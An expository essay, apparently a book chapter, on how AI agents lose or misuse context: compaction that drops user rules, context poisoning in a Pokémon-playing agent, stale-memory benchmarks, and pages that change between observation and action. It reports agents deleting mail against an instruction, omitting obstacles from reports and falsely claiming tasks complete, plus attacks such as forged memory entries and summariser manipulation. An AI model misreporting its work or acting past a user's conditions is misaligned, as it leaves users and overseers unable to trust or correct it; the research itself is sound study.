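A bigger context window postpones compaction, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow an old instruction. *Governance Decay* (2026), which also found that compaction deletes safety constraints, cites work by Gamage in which agents increasingly broke prohibitions as the conversation grew, even though the prohibitions were still in the context. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more material. Repeating an instruction might help in that case, but only if someone still has a copy of it. *Governance Decay* adds that an attacker can make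 a summariser leave out a rule.

### The game notes

A summary can also add something false. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes an example from Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project in which the independent developer Joel Zhang had the model play *Pokémon Blue* through a harness. The run was far too long for one context window, so the agent relied on a list of goals and a running summary.

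At one point guards block the way into a city. In *Pokémon Blue* the player has to bring them a drink from a vending machine, but in a later remake they want an item called tea. The model apparently mixed up the two versions and spent many hours looking for tea, which does not exist in the game it was playing. Google calls the general problem "context poisoning", although no attacker is involved. False statements about the game get into the agent's goals and summary and can take a very long time to undo, and meanwhile the agent pursues impossible or irrelevant goals.

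The agent couldn't tell from the screen whether the tea existed, because an item it hadn't found yet would look the same as one that wasn't in the game. Each failed search was consistent with the tea being somewhere else. The summariser had no independent source either. It was condensing a history full of attempts to find tea, and the obvious summary was that the agent still needed some. For a second run, the developer told the model to act as though it had never played the game. This avoided several false beliefs carried over from other versions, but Google thought it might also have kept the model from using correct knowledge.

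### Errors that stay in view

Even without a summary, a model's earlier mistakes can make its later work less accurate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up at every turn, and asked them to keep a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at a later turn. Models made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering mostly avoided it.

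Most current agents reason before they act, so the result is weaker evidence about them than about the models of 2025. But reasoning can't correct a false premise that the agent has no way to question. If a total is already wrong, adding to it correctly gives another wrong total. Similarly, an agent that starts from the false premise "I need the tea" will keep looking for tea, however well it reasons.

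Agents sometimes overlook evidence on the screen that their own record is wrong. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected situations like this from existing tests, froze each one just before the likely mistake, and asked models for the next action. In one, an agent has to send password notices to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. It has finished with Mike and tries to open Mark's chat, but the click fails and the page still shows Mike's. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's information to Mike. It relies on its record of what it meant to do instead of what the page currently shows. Zhang and colleagues found that such errors persisted in the best models of the time.

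### Reports to people and to other agents

An agent's final report is also a record. Its reader usually doesn't see the tool calls or the errors, so the report has the same weakness as a summary written during compaction.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) describes two tests in which the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out of their reports something that had stopped them from doing the job properly, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made the omissions much less common, so the models seem able to recognize an obstacle as worth reporting when asked to.

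*Agents of Chaos* (2026) found false reports as well as incomplete ones. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting, as ordinary users or as attackers, with agents that had email accounts, file systems and a command line. In several cases an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens. A later section covers agents that report success after carrying out an action twice.

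The reader of a summary may be another agent. In Claude Code, the main agent can send research to a subagent, a second instance with its own context window. According to Anthropic, the files that the subagent reads stay in its window, and the main agent gets back only a summary and a little metadata. This saves space, but if the subagent could not find a file and didn't mention it, the main agent has no sign that anything is missing. Asking every subagent to list what it could not do and the paths of the files it used would at least give the main agent something to check.

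### Keeping instructions outside the summary

The simplest way to protect an instruction is to store it in a file that the harness reloads after every compaction. According to Anthropic's documentation, what happens to an instruction in Claude Code depends on where the user put it.

| Where the instruction is | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` in the project's main folder | The harness loads it again |
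| A rule tied to certain files, or `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | The summariser condenses it with the rest of the conversation |
| A skill (stored instructions for one kind of task) | The harness puts it back, but may shorten it or drop the oldest skills |
| A message in the chat | It survives only if the summariser includes it |

A developer writing as rulestack checked this on a small scale in *What survives /compact in Claude Code*. The main `CLAUDE.md` came back after all eight compactions, but the text of a skill was missing after two of them. An earlier post in the same series tested whether an instruction affected the next session. It did in four runs out of four when it was in `CLAUDE.md`, in three out of four when it was in the agent's automatic memory, and in none when it was left out of both. These runs are too few to tell whether `CLAUDE.md` works better than automatic memory,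 but both are clearly better than leaving the instruction out.

After the deletions, Yue's agent told her that it had written her rule into its memory file and that the same thing would not happen again. According to Tom's Hardware, entries in that file effectively survive compaction. Saving the rule still does not guarantee that the agent will keep its promise, because the model may not follow a rule it has loaded.

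People rarely save a passing remark to a file, so two of the studies above propose preserving constraints automatically. *Lost in Context Compaction* adds a separate extractor that picks out the user's constraints and stores them apart from the task summary. *Governance Decay* proposes Constraint Pinning, which keeps the constraint in the context when the agent makes its decision. Other safeguards rely on the rule being there at that point, and *Governance Decay* argues that compaction can remove it without anyone noticing.

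Protected instructions need to be updated, however. Once Yue has approved a list of deletions, "don't act until I tell you to" no longer applies to that list. If the software keeps her rule but the summariser drops her approval, the agent will keep asking for permission she has already given. That is annoying, but much less harmful than acting without permission.

The harness can enforce a rule as clear as Yue's without relying on the model. It can let the agent read and label mail but block deletions until she approves them. Like the deletion protection on Amazon's databases, this works whatever the agent's summary contains.

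### Keeping the full log

When OpenClaw and Inspect compact a conversation, they keep the whole history and shorten only what the model receives, so an agent could in principle look up anything missing from the summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested this by writing the full context to a file before each compaction. The file did not consistently improve scores over an ordinary summary. One reason may be that scores had barely fallen, so there was little to recover. Another may be that an agent won't search for missing text unless it suspects a gap, and the summary gives no sign of one. Yue's agent could have searched its log for "don't action", but only if something had prompted it to check whether she had set any conditions. A harness could require that search before every deletion. A person could also compare the log with the summary afterwards to see whether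 compaction dropped the instruction.

*CliffCompaction* (Dettmers, 2026) describes software that shortens the history only by cutting or dropping text, without rewriting it. Each pass starts from the original messages, not from an earlier condensed version. This should prevent drift in which a summariser turns "suggest what to delete" into "delete". On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the method reduced costs by up to half while performance stayed level or improved. But the agent still loses whatever the software cuts, just as it loses what a summariser omits, and a false belief in the original messages remains unless the cut happens to remove it.

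### A separate memory agent

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that an agent may ignore information it still has. For example, it may read a requirement early on and then break it while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry a command that has already failed. They add a second model that monitors the agent and decides when to remind it of something.

The memory agent runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals. Each time, it receives the task description, the recent part of the log and its own notes, called the memory bank. The bank has a section for stable facts and requirements, a section for what the working agent has tried and how it turned out, and a status note that the working agent never sees. The memory agent first adds or deletes entries in the bank. It then either writes a short reminder, which the harness includes in the next request to the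 working agent, or sends nothing, because needless reminders use tokens and can distract the working agent.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6 to 45.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 55.0 to 61.8 per cent on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service under a company's rules. Selective reminders worked better than showing the working agent the whole memory bank, reminding it every time, or having the memory agent give general advice. Part of the gain may come from pairing a weaker model with a stronger one. When Opus 4.6 did both jobs, its success rate rose by only 2.4 and 2.5 percentage points. These smaller gains are probably a better guide to what the memory itself contributes.

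These gains are in completed tasks, and it is less clear how well the method would protect an instruction like Yue's. The memory agent would have to see the message while it was still in the recent part of the log, save it, and remind the working agent of it just before the first deletion. It could also make the Pokémon problem worse by saving "the guards want tea" as a stable fact and repeating it at every guard post. Wu and colleagues gave the memory agent a tool for deleting outdated or incorrect entries but none for inspecting the environment, so it can correct its notes only from what the working agent happens to look at.

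## Old maps of a changed world: experiments on stale memory

Unlike the Pokémon agent's belief about tea, which was wrong from the start, a stale record was correct when it was made. An agent that resumes work after weeks away will almost certainly have some stale records, and several studies from 2026 tested what agents do with them. In the simplest study, the agent had an old map and an accurate view of the present, and it often died because it followed the map.

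### A frozen lake and 64 notes

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses FrozenLake, a standard test game. The agent has to cross an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite corner, moving one square at a time. About a quarter of the squares are holes. Stepping into a hole kills the agent, and the game lasts at most 50 steps.

The agent's memory holds one line of text for each of the 64 squares, such as "SAFE at (2,5): Frozen ice, safe to walk". Every line is true of the original grid. The software then turns some ice into holes and some holes into ice, always leaving a route to the goal. It does this in one of three patterns:

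- Scattered: five to seven changes anywhere on the grid, before the agent starts.
- Clustered: 12 to 16 requested changes close together, also before the start. On average this makes about nine of the 64 entries stale.
- During the walk: at every fifth step there is a 70 per cent chance that two squares change. The agent sees the new grid before its next move, so this does not test changes that happen in the middle of an action, which the next section covers.

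The same model chose every step under four memory strategies, which differed only in the memory entries included in its prompt. One strategy included all 64 entries unchecked, and another included none. In the other two, the model compared the entries with the current grid, and the software removed those the model judged stale. One of these checked all 64 entries in a single request, and the other checked them in batches of ten.

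The table shows how often the agent died after clustered changes, in per cent. Each figure covers 250 games on the same 50 grids.

| Model | All entries, unchecked | Filtered in one request | Filtered in batches | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4 | 66.0 | 31.6 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6 | 34.8 | 31.2 | 30.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

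GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the most dramatic result, but the newer models were also affected. GLM-5.1 died in four of 250 games without memory and in 54 with the unchecked notes. The difference was small for Qwen3.6-Plus. Across the four models and three patterns, unchecked memory led to more deaths than no memory in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was GLM-5.1 with changes during the walk.

GLM-5.1's results for the batch filter and the single-request filter are identical in all three patterns. That is odd, because only the batch filter repeats its check whenever the grid changes. The comparison between the filters therefore depends on the other three models.

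### The agent could see the holes

These results are striking because the prompt always included the whole current grid, square by square. When a stale entry was wrong about a hole, the correct information was elsewhere in the same prompt, yet the model often acted on the stale entry.

In one set of games with GPT-4o, the square at (5,4) had changed from ice to a hole. With unchecked memory, the agent walked straight into the hole and died at step 9. With filtered memory, it took a detour and reached the goal at step 26. Without memory, it wandered until it ran out of steps.

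The timing of the deaths fits this explanation. With unchecked memory, GPT-4o's fatal games lasted 8.5 steps on average and its successful ones 14.5, close to the minimum of 14. The agent seems to have followed a remembered path until it reached a square that had melted.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a similar failure in four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each had a stale note and a tool that gave the authoritative answer. Without the note, the models were right at least 98 per cent of the time. With it, the smallest model did significantly worse. The other three did too once the researchers made the note more plausible. One way was to make it look more recent, so a date helps an agent judge a record only if the date is right.

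However, the frozen lake experiment can't show whether memory is useful, because the model could see the whole grid. A memory entry could only repeat what was in view or, if false, contradict it. Agents in real work keep notes because they can't see everything at once, so the low death rates without memory don't justify running such agents without notes.

An ordinary route-finding program could have solved every scattered or clustered grid, so GPT-4o's 28 per cent death rate without memory is due to poor planning. Filtered memory seemed to help it a little in the other two patterns, where it died less often than with no memory. In all three patterns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse with filtered memory than with none.

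### How the filter works

The batch filter checks memory at reading time, just before the agent uses it:

1. The software splits the 64 entries into batches of ten, with four left over.
2. For each batch, the model receives the current grid and the entries. It answers yes or no to whether each entry is stale, with a short reason.
3. The software removes the entries marked stale and passes the rest to the agent.
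4. If the grid changes during the game, the software repeats the check from the original 64 entries.

Sun and Zhang first considered asking models for a staleness score between 0 and 1, but the scores meant different things for different models. About 80 per cent of the entries that GPT-4o scored at 0.6 were stale, compared with only about 35 per cent of those that Claude gave the same score. A yes-or-no question avoids having to choose a threshold for each model.

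Checking entries in batches is cheaper but somewhat less accurate. Accuracy here is measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model marks most of the stale entries and few of the others. When GPT-4o checked entries one at a time, it scored 0.941 and needed 64 requests. Batches of ten scored 0.914 with seven requests, and batches of twenty scored 0.878 with four. This decline may explain why checking all 64 entries at once helped GPT-4o so little.

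The filter treats each memory entry as a hint in Lampson's sense and the current grid as the truth. This works here because getting a complete and accurate view of the grid takes no effort. A later section covers when a fresh look is worth the effort.

### The same check on pictures

Sun and Zhang repeated the check with a picture of the grid instead of a text listing. Ice was pale blue, holes were nearly black, and every square showed its coordinates. The memory entries were still text.

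All four models in the table had F1 scores above 0.88 on the text version. On pictures, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887, almost the same as on text. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 0.13, GPT-4o's by 0.60 and GLM-5.1's by 0.83, to 0.067. Qwen's result shows that the pictures were legible.

GLM-5.1 marked 4.5 per cent of the entries as stale when a "safe" square had become a hole and 5.0 per cent when the square was still safe, so its answers hardly depended on the picture. In one reply it described a dark hole as light blue ice that matched the memory entry. It reported complete confidence in all 6,400 judgements, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have removed any mistakes. GPT-4o, by contrast, often wrote that it couldn't reliably make out a square's colour, or mixed up neighbouring squares.

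This seriously limits the usefulness of checking a record against the world. If the model restates the record instead of reporting what it observes, the check will always pass, and the agent's log will contain a verification that never happened.

The study's only hint that old notes can help also comes from a small trial of the game with pictures. GLM-5.1 never reached the goal in 90 games without memory, but did so in 16 of 90 with the unchecked notes. GPT-4o went from four successes to 12. Most of the old notes were still true, and a model that can't read the picture may do better with slightly wrong notes than with none. Qwen, which could read the pictures, did no better with the unchecked notes. The trial used only ten grids, so these results are suggestive at most.

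### Reading the world correctly and acting badly

Removing a stale entry did not always save the agent. Sun and Zhang report that, in runs with the batch filter and clustered changes, all of GPT-4o's deaths on changed squares happened in games where the filter's F1 was above 0.9. They conclude that the filter had removed the misleading entry and the agent stepped into the hole anyway.

That doesn't quite follow, because an F1 of 0.9 is compatible with missed entries, which caused some of the late deaths, according to the paper's appendix. A more convincing test used the true list of stale entries, so that no false notes remained, and GPT-4o's success rate changed by no more than two percentage points. Most of its remaining failures must have had another cause.

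Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, built a test that measures the two abilities separately. A model manages the stock of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. It can't directly observe six things that affect its costs, such as port congestion, the health of a supplier and the level of demand, and has only a weekly dashboard of imperfect signs. Each week it must write its assessment of the situation before placing an order. A second model lists the problems mentioned in that text, which shows whether the first model identified a blocked port, for example, regardless of what it ordered.

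To judge the orders, the researchers compare the agent's costs with those of two programs. The simpler one tops up the stock to a fixed level every week and ignores the signs. The other maintains a belief state like the robot's in Kaelbling and colleagues' paper, using the same dashboard as the agent, and picks the cheapest option across about 200 simulated futures. The agent's skill is

skill = (cost of simple program − cost of agent) / (cost of simple program − cost of belief-state program)

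In one run the simple program spent $9,101, the belief-state program $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A negative score means the agent would have spent less by ignoring the signs.

Each of the four models noticed 84 to 88 per cent of the problems, usually in the week the problems began. But average skill was 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models with negative scores named the problems slightly sooner than the other two.

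In the run above, Claude correctly identified the congested port. By week 22 its shelves had been empty for two weeks, but it ordered nothing because it already had 104 units in transit, which were stuck behind the port. Its record of past orders was accurate, but it treated the goods as though they would soon arrive. DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when a canal closed for two weeks. It locked in its freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week.

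During long port closures, 34 to 43 per cent of the weeks Claude diagnosed correctly still ended in a shortage, partly because the problems in those weeks were severe. Over all runs, Claude ran out of stock in 34 per cent of the troubled weeks it diagnosed and 19 per cent of those it missed, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice.

The comparison with the belief-state program is also not entirely even, because that program knows the exact probability that a problem will last another week, while the models have only a general description. Naming a blocked port is much easier than judging how long to plan for it to stay blocked. Some of the lost skill may therefore come from the models' missing knowledge instead of a failure to act on what they know. Still, the simple program doesn't know the probability either, and it beat two of the models.

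The same gap appears with stored facts. In the harder cases in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system gave the agent the correct, latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 of those times. Better retrieval made little difference. Testing only whether the model received the right record will overstate how much the memory helps.

### Changes that nobody announces

On the frozen lake, each stale entry directly contradicts the current grid, but in conversation people often mention a change without saying which earlier facts it affects. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. They wrote 400 scenarios, each with an early statement and a later one that makes the first out of date without directly contradicting it. They placed each pair in a history of 50 chat sessions, about 150,000 tokens long.

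In one example, a user tells the assistant about a daily ten-mile bike ride to the office. Later the user complains that the doctor wants a leg cast to stay on for at least six more weeks. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but it rules out the bike for now. The researchers then ask three kinds of question:

- A direct question about the old fact: does the user still commute by bike? The assistant should answer that this is probably no longer true.
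- A question that assumes the old fact: since the user enjoys the ride, which new scenic route could they take tomorrow? The assistant should point out the problem.
- An everyday request that mentions neither fact: the user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there. The assistant should suggest something like a taxi.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems. CUPMem is the researchers' own prototype and runs on the small model GPT-4o-mini.

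| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old fact | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini scored 55.2 per cent, the highest of any existing system. When asked directly, it usually said that the old fact no longer held, but it went along with most questions that assumed the old fact was still true. Some of this may be deference to the user, since a confident question about tomorrow's bike route could mean that the cast has come off early, and the assistant can't check. But it could have mentioned the cast and asked whether it was off, and that answer would have passed.

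Conflicts like the one between the cast and the bike were harder than conflicts about a single fact, such as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. On direct questions, Gemini scored 92 per cent on the single-fact conflicts and 69 per cent on the harder ones.

Chao and colleagues traced a failure in LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. One user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem stored the Austin entries but kept the Seattle entry. When asked directly, it correctly answered that the user had moved. But when it was asked for neighbourhood resources as if the user still lived in Seattle, its search ranked the Seattle entry first and the highest-ranked Austin entry tenth, and its answer began with advice about Seattle.

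This was typical. For direct questions, the search found the new information in 78 per cent of cases but ranked it first in only 5 per cent. An old statement tends to resemble the question more closely because they share a topic, such as bikes or Seattle. LightMem could in principle have resolved the conflict when it stored the new fact. It had the matching old entry available in 60.5 per cent of cases, but classified only 3.3 per cent of those entries as needing an update.

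CUPMem does this work when it writes to memory. When a new statement arrives, it searches for old entries that the change could affect, including those about other parts of the user's life. It then keeps each one, replaces it or marks it as stale. If it can tell that an old fact is no longer safe to rely on but not what has replaced it, it marks the current state as unknown. With the same small model, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Yet CUPMem handled only 37.5 per cent of the everyday requests correctly, so correcting the memory often did not change what the assistant recommended. The follow-up *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) therefore tries to repair the responses themselves.

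Newer results are higher. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, adapted the harder half of the scenarios to an agent that rejoins a team after an absence. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 per cent on its own and 88.8 per cent when a separate step checked, on the agent's return, which memories later events had undermined. The two studies set up the task differently, so these scores can't be compared directly with the 55.2 per cent.

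On a smaller set of scenarios with a Qwen model, CUPMem was 80.6 per cent accurate, compared with 58.9 per cent for this check, but it used four times as many tokens. Much of that token use comes from checking each new statement against the old entries, whether or not anyone ever asks about them.

### When the old conditions return

The cast comes off in about six weeks, and the user may start cycling again. An assistant that had deleted the entry about the bike would have to relearn it. Chao and colleagues' test doesn't cover this case, because they timed their questions so that the later statement still applied.

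*LongBusBench* (Hu and Wang, 2026) simulates bus routes from four Chinese cities. A bus that falls behind has more passengers to pick up, so it takes longer to load and falls further behind, while the bus after it catches up. To keep the buses apart, a controller can hold some of them at stops for up to 90 seconds. Every 15 minutes the agent chooses one of seven programmes, six that hold buses in different ways and one that never holds them. Its memory has a card for each programme with results from earlier days.

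The simulated day lasts eight hours. After one hour the conditions change, and for the next four hours the best programme according to the agent's memory is at least 10 per cent worse than the best alternative. Then the original conditions return for the last three hours. Nobody tells the agent about either change.

The researchers' agent, MEMBus, follows fixed rules for retiring and restoring cards. Each card starts with three points of support and includes a prediction of how the queues at stops will develop. If the queues are far from the prediction at a review, the card loses a point. When a card has no points left, MEMBus suspends it, archives it and tries other programmes. It reactivates the card if the queues match the card's prediction at two reviews in a row.

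The comparison agent had the same programmes and past results, but used a memory modelled on ExpeL, an earlier method that draws general lessons from experience. On average, MEMBus dropped the stored programme 2.47 hours after conditions changed, and the comparison agent dropped it after 3.75 hours. When the old conditions returned, MEMBus resumed the programme in 98 per cent of the runs in which it had dropped it, compared with 12 per cent for the comparison agent.

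Those percentages cover only 11 routes and leave out runs in which an agent never dropped the programme. Over all runs, MEMBus used the stored programme in 80 per cent of reviews in the last three hours and the other agent did so in 67 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Passengers waited only 5.9 per cent less with MEMBus in the last three hours and 3.0 per cent less over the day. The fixed rules account for most of the improvement, because the language model usually followed their recommendations.

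Hu and Wang also switched the rules on and off separately, in a version with no language model. With all the rules off, the average wait in the last three hours was 461 seconds. Suspending cards without reactivating them added 126 seconds to that. An agent that is good at discarding stale records but can't restore them may therefore do worse than one that never discards anything.

The rules can fail because the condition stored with a record can also be wrong. When the researchers replaced one card with a forged one that included its own false prediction, MEMBus suspended it in 43 of 48 runs but later reactivated it in 42, because the queues had come close enough to the forged prediction for the card to pass.

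### Keeping a stale record with its conditions

The bus cards suggest that a memory entry should include the circumstances in which it holds. An assistant that has stored only "Commutes by bike" has no condition to check when the user mentions a cast. If the entry is instead "Commutes by bike when fit to ride; in a leg cast since 3 March, for at least six weeks", the assistant can see why it doesn't apply now and when to ask again.

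*PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing agent memory, makes a similar distinction. A stale entry may no longer support a current decision but can still be accurate as history. The method also tracks which memories depend on one another, so a change of address leads the agent to recheck its restaurant suggestions and assumptions about commuting.

However, the entries returned alongside the right record can matter as much as whether the search finds that record, so showing an agent everything in its memory is not the solution. *StaleBench* (2026) compares two versions of a memory system that ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions and differed only in the other entries they returned. When the entries had no dates, the accuracy of the final answers differed by 65.6 percentage points.

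In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.8 per cent on the harder scenarios when it returned to the team with all its old memory, and 8.8 per cent when it returned with none. The selective check that reached 88.8 per cent could archive rejected entries for later audit, but it did not pass them to the returning agent. For the commuter in the cast, the assistant would archive the bike entry and restore it when the commuter reports that the leg has healed.

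## Web pages that change between the look and the click

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Forbes homepage to show that even a fresh observation can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. When the page first appears, the agent finds the link it wants and decides to click on it. Before it clicks, an advertisement loads over part of the page, so the click lands on the advertisement and takes the agent to the wrong page.

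A person would see the advertisement appear and move the pointer, but the agent usually doesn't look at the page again while the model is deciding what to do. The stale notes in the previous section could be hours or weeks old, whereas here the agent acts on a view of the page from perhaps ten seconds ago.

### The check-to-use gap

The check-to-use gap is the time between observing a state and acting on it. It is a known security problem in file systems, where a program may check that it is allowed to open a file and an attacker then swaps in a different file under the same name before the program opens it. For an agent, most of the gap is the model's thinking time. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks and found gaps of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds, with an average of 6.5.

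Most changes during the gap are harmless. Jiang and colleagues define the harmful ones by what the action refers to. Let *s₁* be the state of the page when the agent looks and *s₂* its state when the agent acts. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent has a problem if

s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

A ticking clock on the page meets only the first condition. The Forbes page meets both, because a click at the same point on the screen would land on the link at first and on the advertisement a few seconds later.

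Thinking for longer may produce a better decision, but it also lengthens the delay between looking and acting. Pan, Li and colleagues measured this trade-off in *The World Won't Wait* (2026), using six types of video game, including Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused for each response, but when they kept running it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model looked, but the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moved every 667. The snake was therefore one square further down when it turned, and it soon hit a deadly object.

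Web pages rarely change as fast as a video game, so these scores don't indicate how often agents fail on the web. But they show that a test can rank two models in the wrong order if it pauses the world while they think. Pan and colleagues also had the slower model, GPT-6.1-sol, study Jev's failures between games and write instructions for it. This gave Jev the benefit of the slower model's reasoning without having to wait for it during play, and raised Jev's average to 24.19.

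### Fourteen test cases and ten agents

Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb to test agents on changing pages. It has nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real websites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. The cases cover three kinds of change. The researchers ran ten open-source agents on all the pages and cases.

| Kind of change | Example | Agents that failed |
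|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the button for entering a news site | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the agent may pay at most $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed the five layout cases and failed the remaining nine.

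The agents that failed the layout cases did so because they click at screen coordinates, and the click goes to whatever is there when it arrives. The three that passed name an element of the page, such as a particular button, and the browser finds it wherever it has moved. If the button has disappeared, the click usually fails, which is much safer than clicking something else. Reading the page's structure is not enough by itself, since an agent called Midscene does that but still clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

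Naming the element doesn't help when the price changes. The "Buy" button is the same and hasn't moved, so the agent clicks it correctly, but it decided to buy based on the old price. In the ticket example, the next page doesn't show the new price either, so the agent can't notice the change there.

The fixed schedules make these failures easy to reproduce, but they also prevent the results from being used to estimate how often agents fail in ordinary browsing. Some of the real cases are also very strict. On Yahoo Finance, an agent fails if it reports a share price that has changed since it looked, which is hard to avoid when the price updates every few seconds and the model takes longer than that to answer. Most users would accept a price from ten seconds ago if the agent also gave the time.

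### Checking the page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to watch the page while the model thinks:

1. When the agent looks at the page, the software attaches two monitors that are built into browsers. One records changes to the page's elements and text, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The model plans its next action while the monitors run.
3. Just before the action, the software checks whether the monitors have recorded anything.
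4. If they have not, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels it and alerts the user.

The researchers added this check to OpenAI's sample agent, one of the seven that had failed everything, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case went wrong in at least one run without the check, and none did with it. Warning the model in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no difference, because the model still had only the old view of the page. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for the model's reasoning.

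This result covers wrong actions but doesn't show whether the agent finishes its task. Cancelling a purchase at $700 is what the user wanted. Cancelling the submission of an expired password avoids a pointless attempt, but the agent still isn't logged in, and it will fail again if it takes as long to submit the next one.

The page can also change undetected during a gap of about 0.13 seconds, because the browser reports changes to the monitors with a slight delay and the final check and the click are separate commands. If planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, with every length equally likely, an attacker who picks the best moment to change the page has a chance of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 per cent, of hitting the gap. The researchers hit it less often than that, twice in 1,000 trials with a fixed time and three times in 1,000 with random times, perhaps because planning times varied more than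 the formula assumes.

Software inside the browser can do better than an outside program. The source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, includes a check that compares the live page with an agent's last observation immediately before the agent acts. According to a comment in the code, the browser runs this check synchronously, so its own state can't change between the check and the action. If the check fails, the browser logs the failure and ends the request. The check can't detect a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the page.

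### Pages that never stay still

A check that reacts to every change is impractical on a busy page. Jiang and colleagues' monitors ignore purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, but the researchers acknowledge that rotating advertisements and other routine updates can cause needless interruptions. On a page with a live share price, a rule that cancels after any non-cosmetic change would stop almost every action, including a click on the help link.

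A coarser comparison causes fewer false alarms but misses more changes. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that takes a "fingerprint" of the page before and after each action to check whether the action had any effect. The fingerprint includes the address, the number of elements, the length of the text and the scroll position. Ticking clocks and rotating banners don't affect it, but neither would a price rise from $500 to $700, because the text would stay the same length. Han found this weakness when one tooltip replaced another of equal length, and added a more exact text comparison for such cases.

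Comparing screenshots has a different weakness. Xu's software takes a new screenshot just before each click and compares it with the one given to the model. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds and caused no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but it almost never caught changes to a page's behaviour that left its appearance unchanged.

The agent would do better to check only what its decision depends on. For the ticket, that means the price and the "Buy" button. Jiang and colleagues propose a browser feature along these lines, in which the agent submits an action together with a condition, such as the identity of the target element. The browser would carry out the action only if the condition still held. Otherwise it would return an error, and the agent would look at the page again.

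### Gaps between tool calls

An agent that never opens a browser has the same problem. It may find a free hour in a calendar with one tool call and book it with the next, after a colleague has taken it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of such gaps in agents, *Mind the Gap*. They took 66 banking, travel, Slack and office tasks from an existing benchmark and called the collection TOCTOU-Bench, after the security term "time of check to time of use". They judged that 56 of the tasks contained a call that read something and a later call that relied on it being unchanged.

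They tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that checked for risky pairs of tools found only 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. It relied on descriptions of the tools and didn't use the user's request.

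The third defence, tool fusion, combines a risky pair of calls into one tool that runs both without returning to the model in between. With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, but the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell only from 12 to 8 per cent. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear why only 12 per cent of runs counted as vulnerable when 56 of the 66 tasks did.

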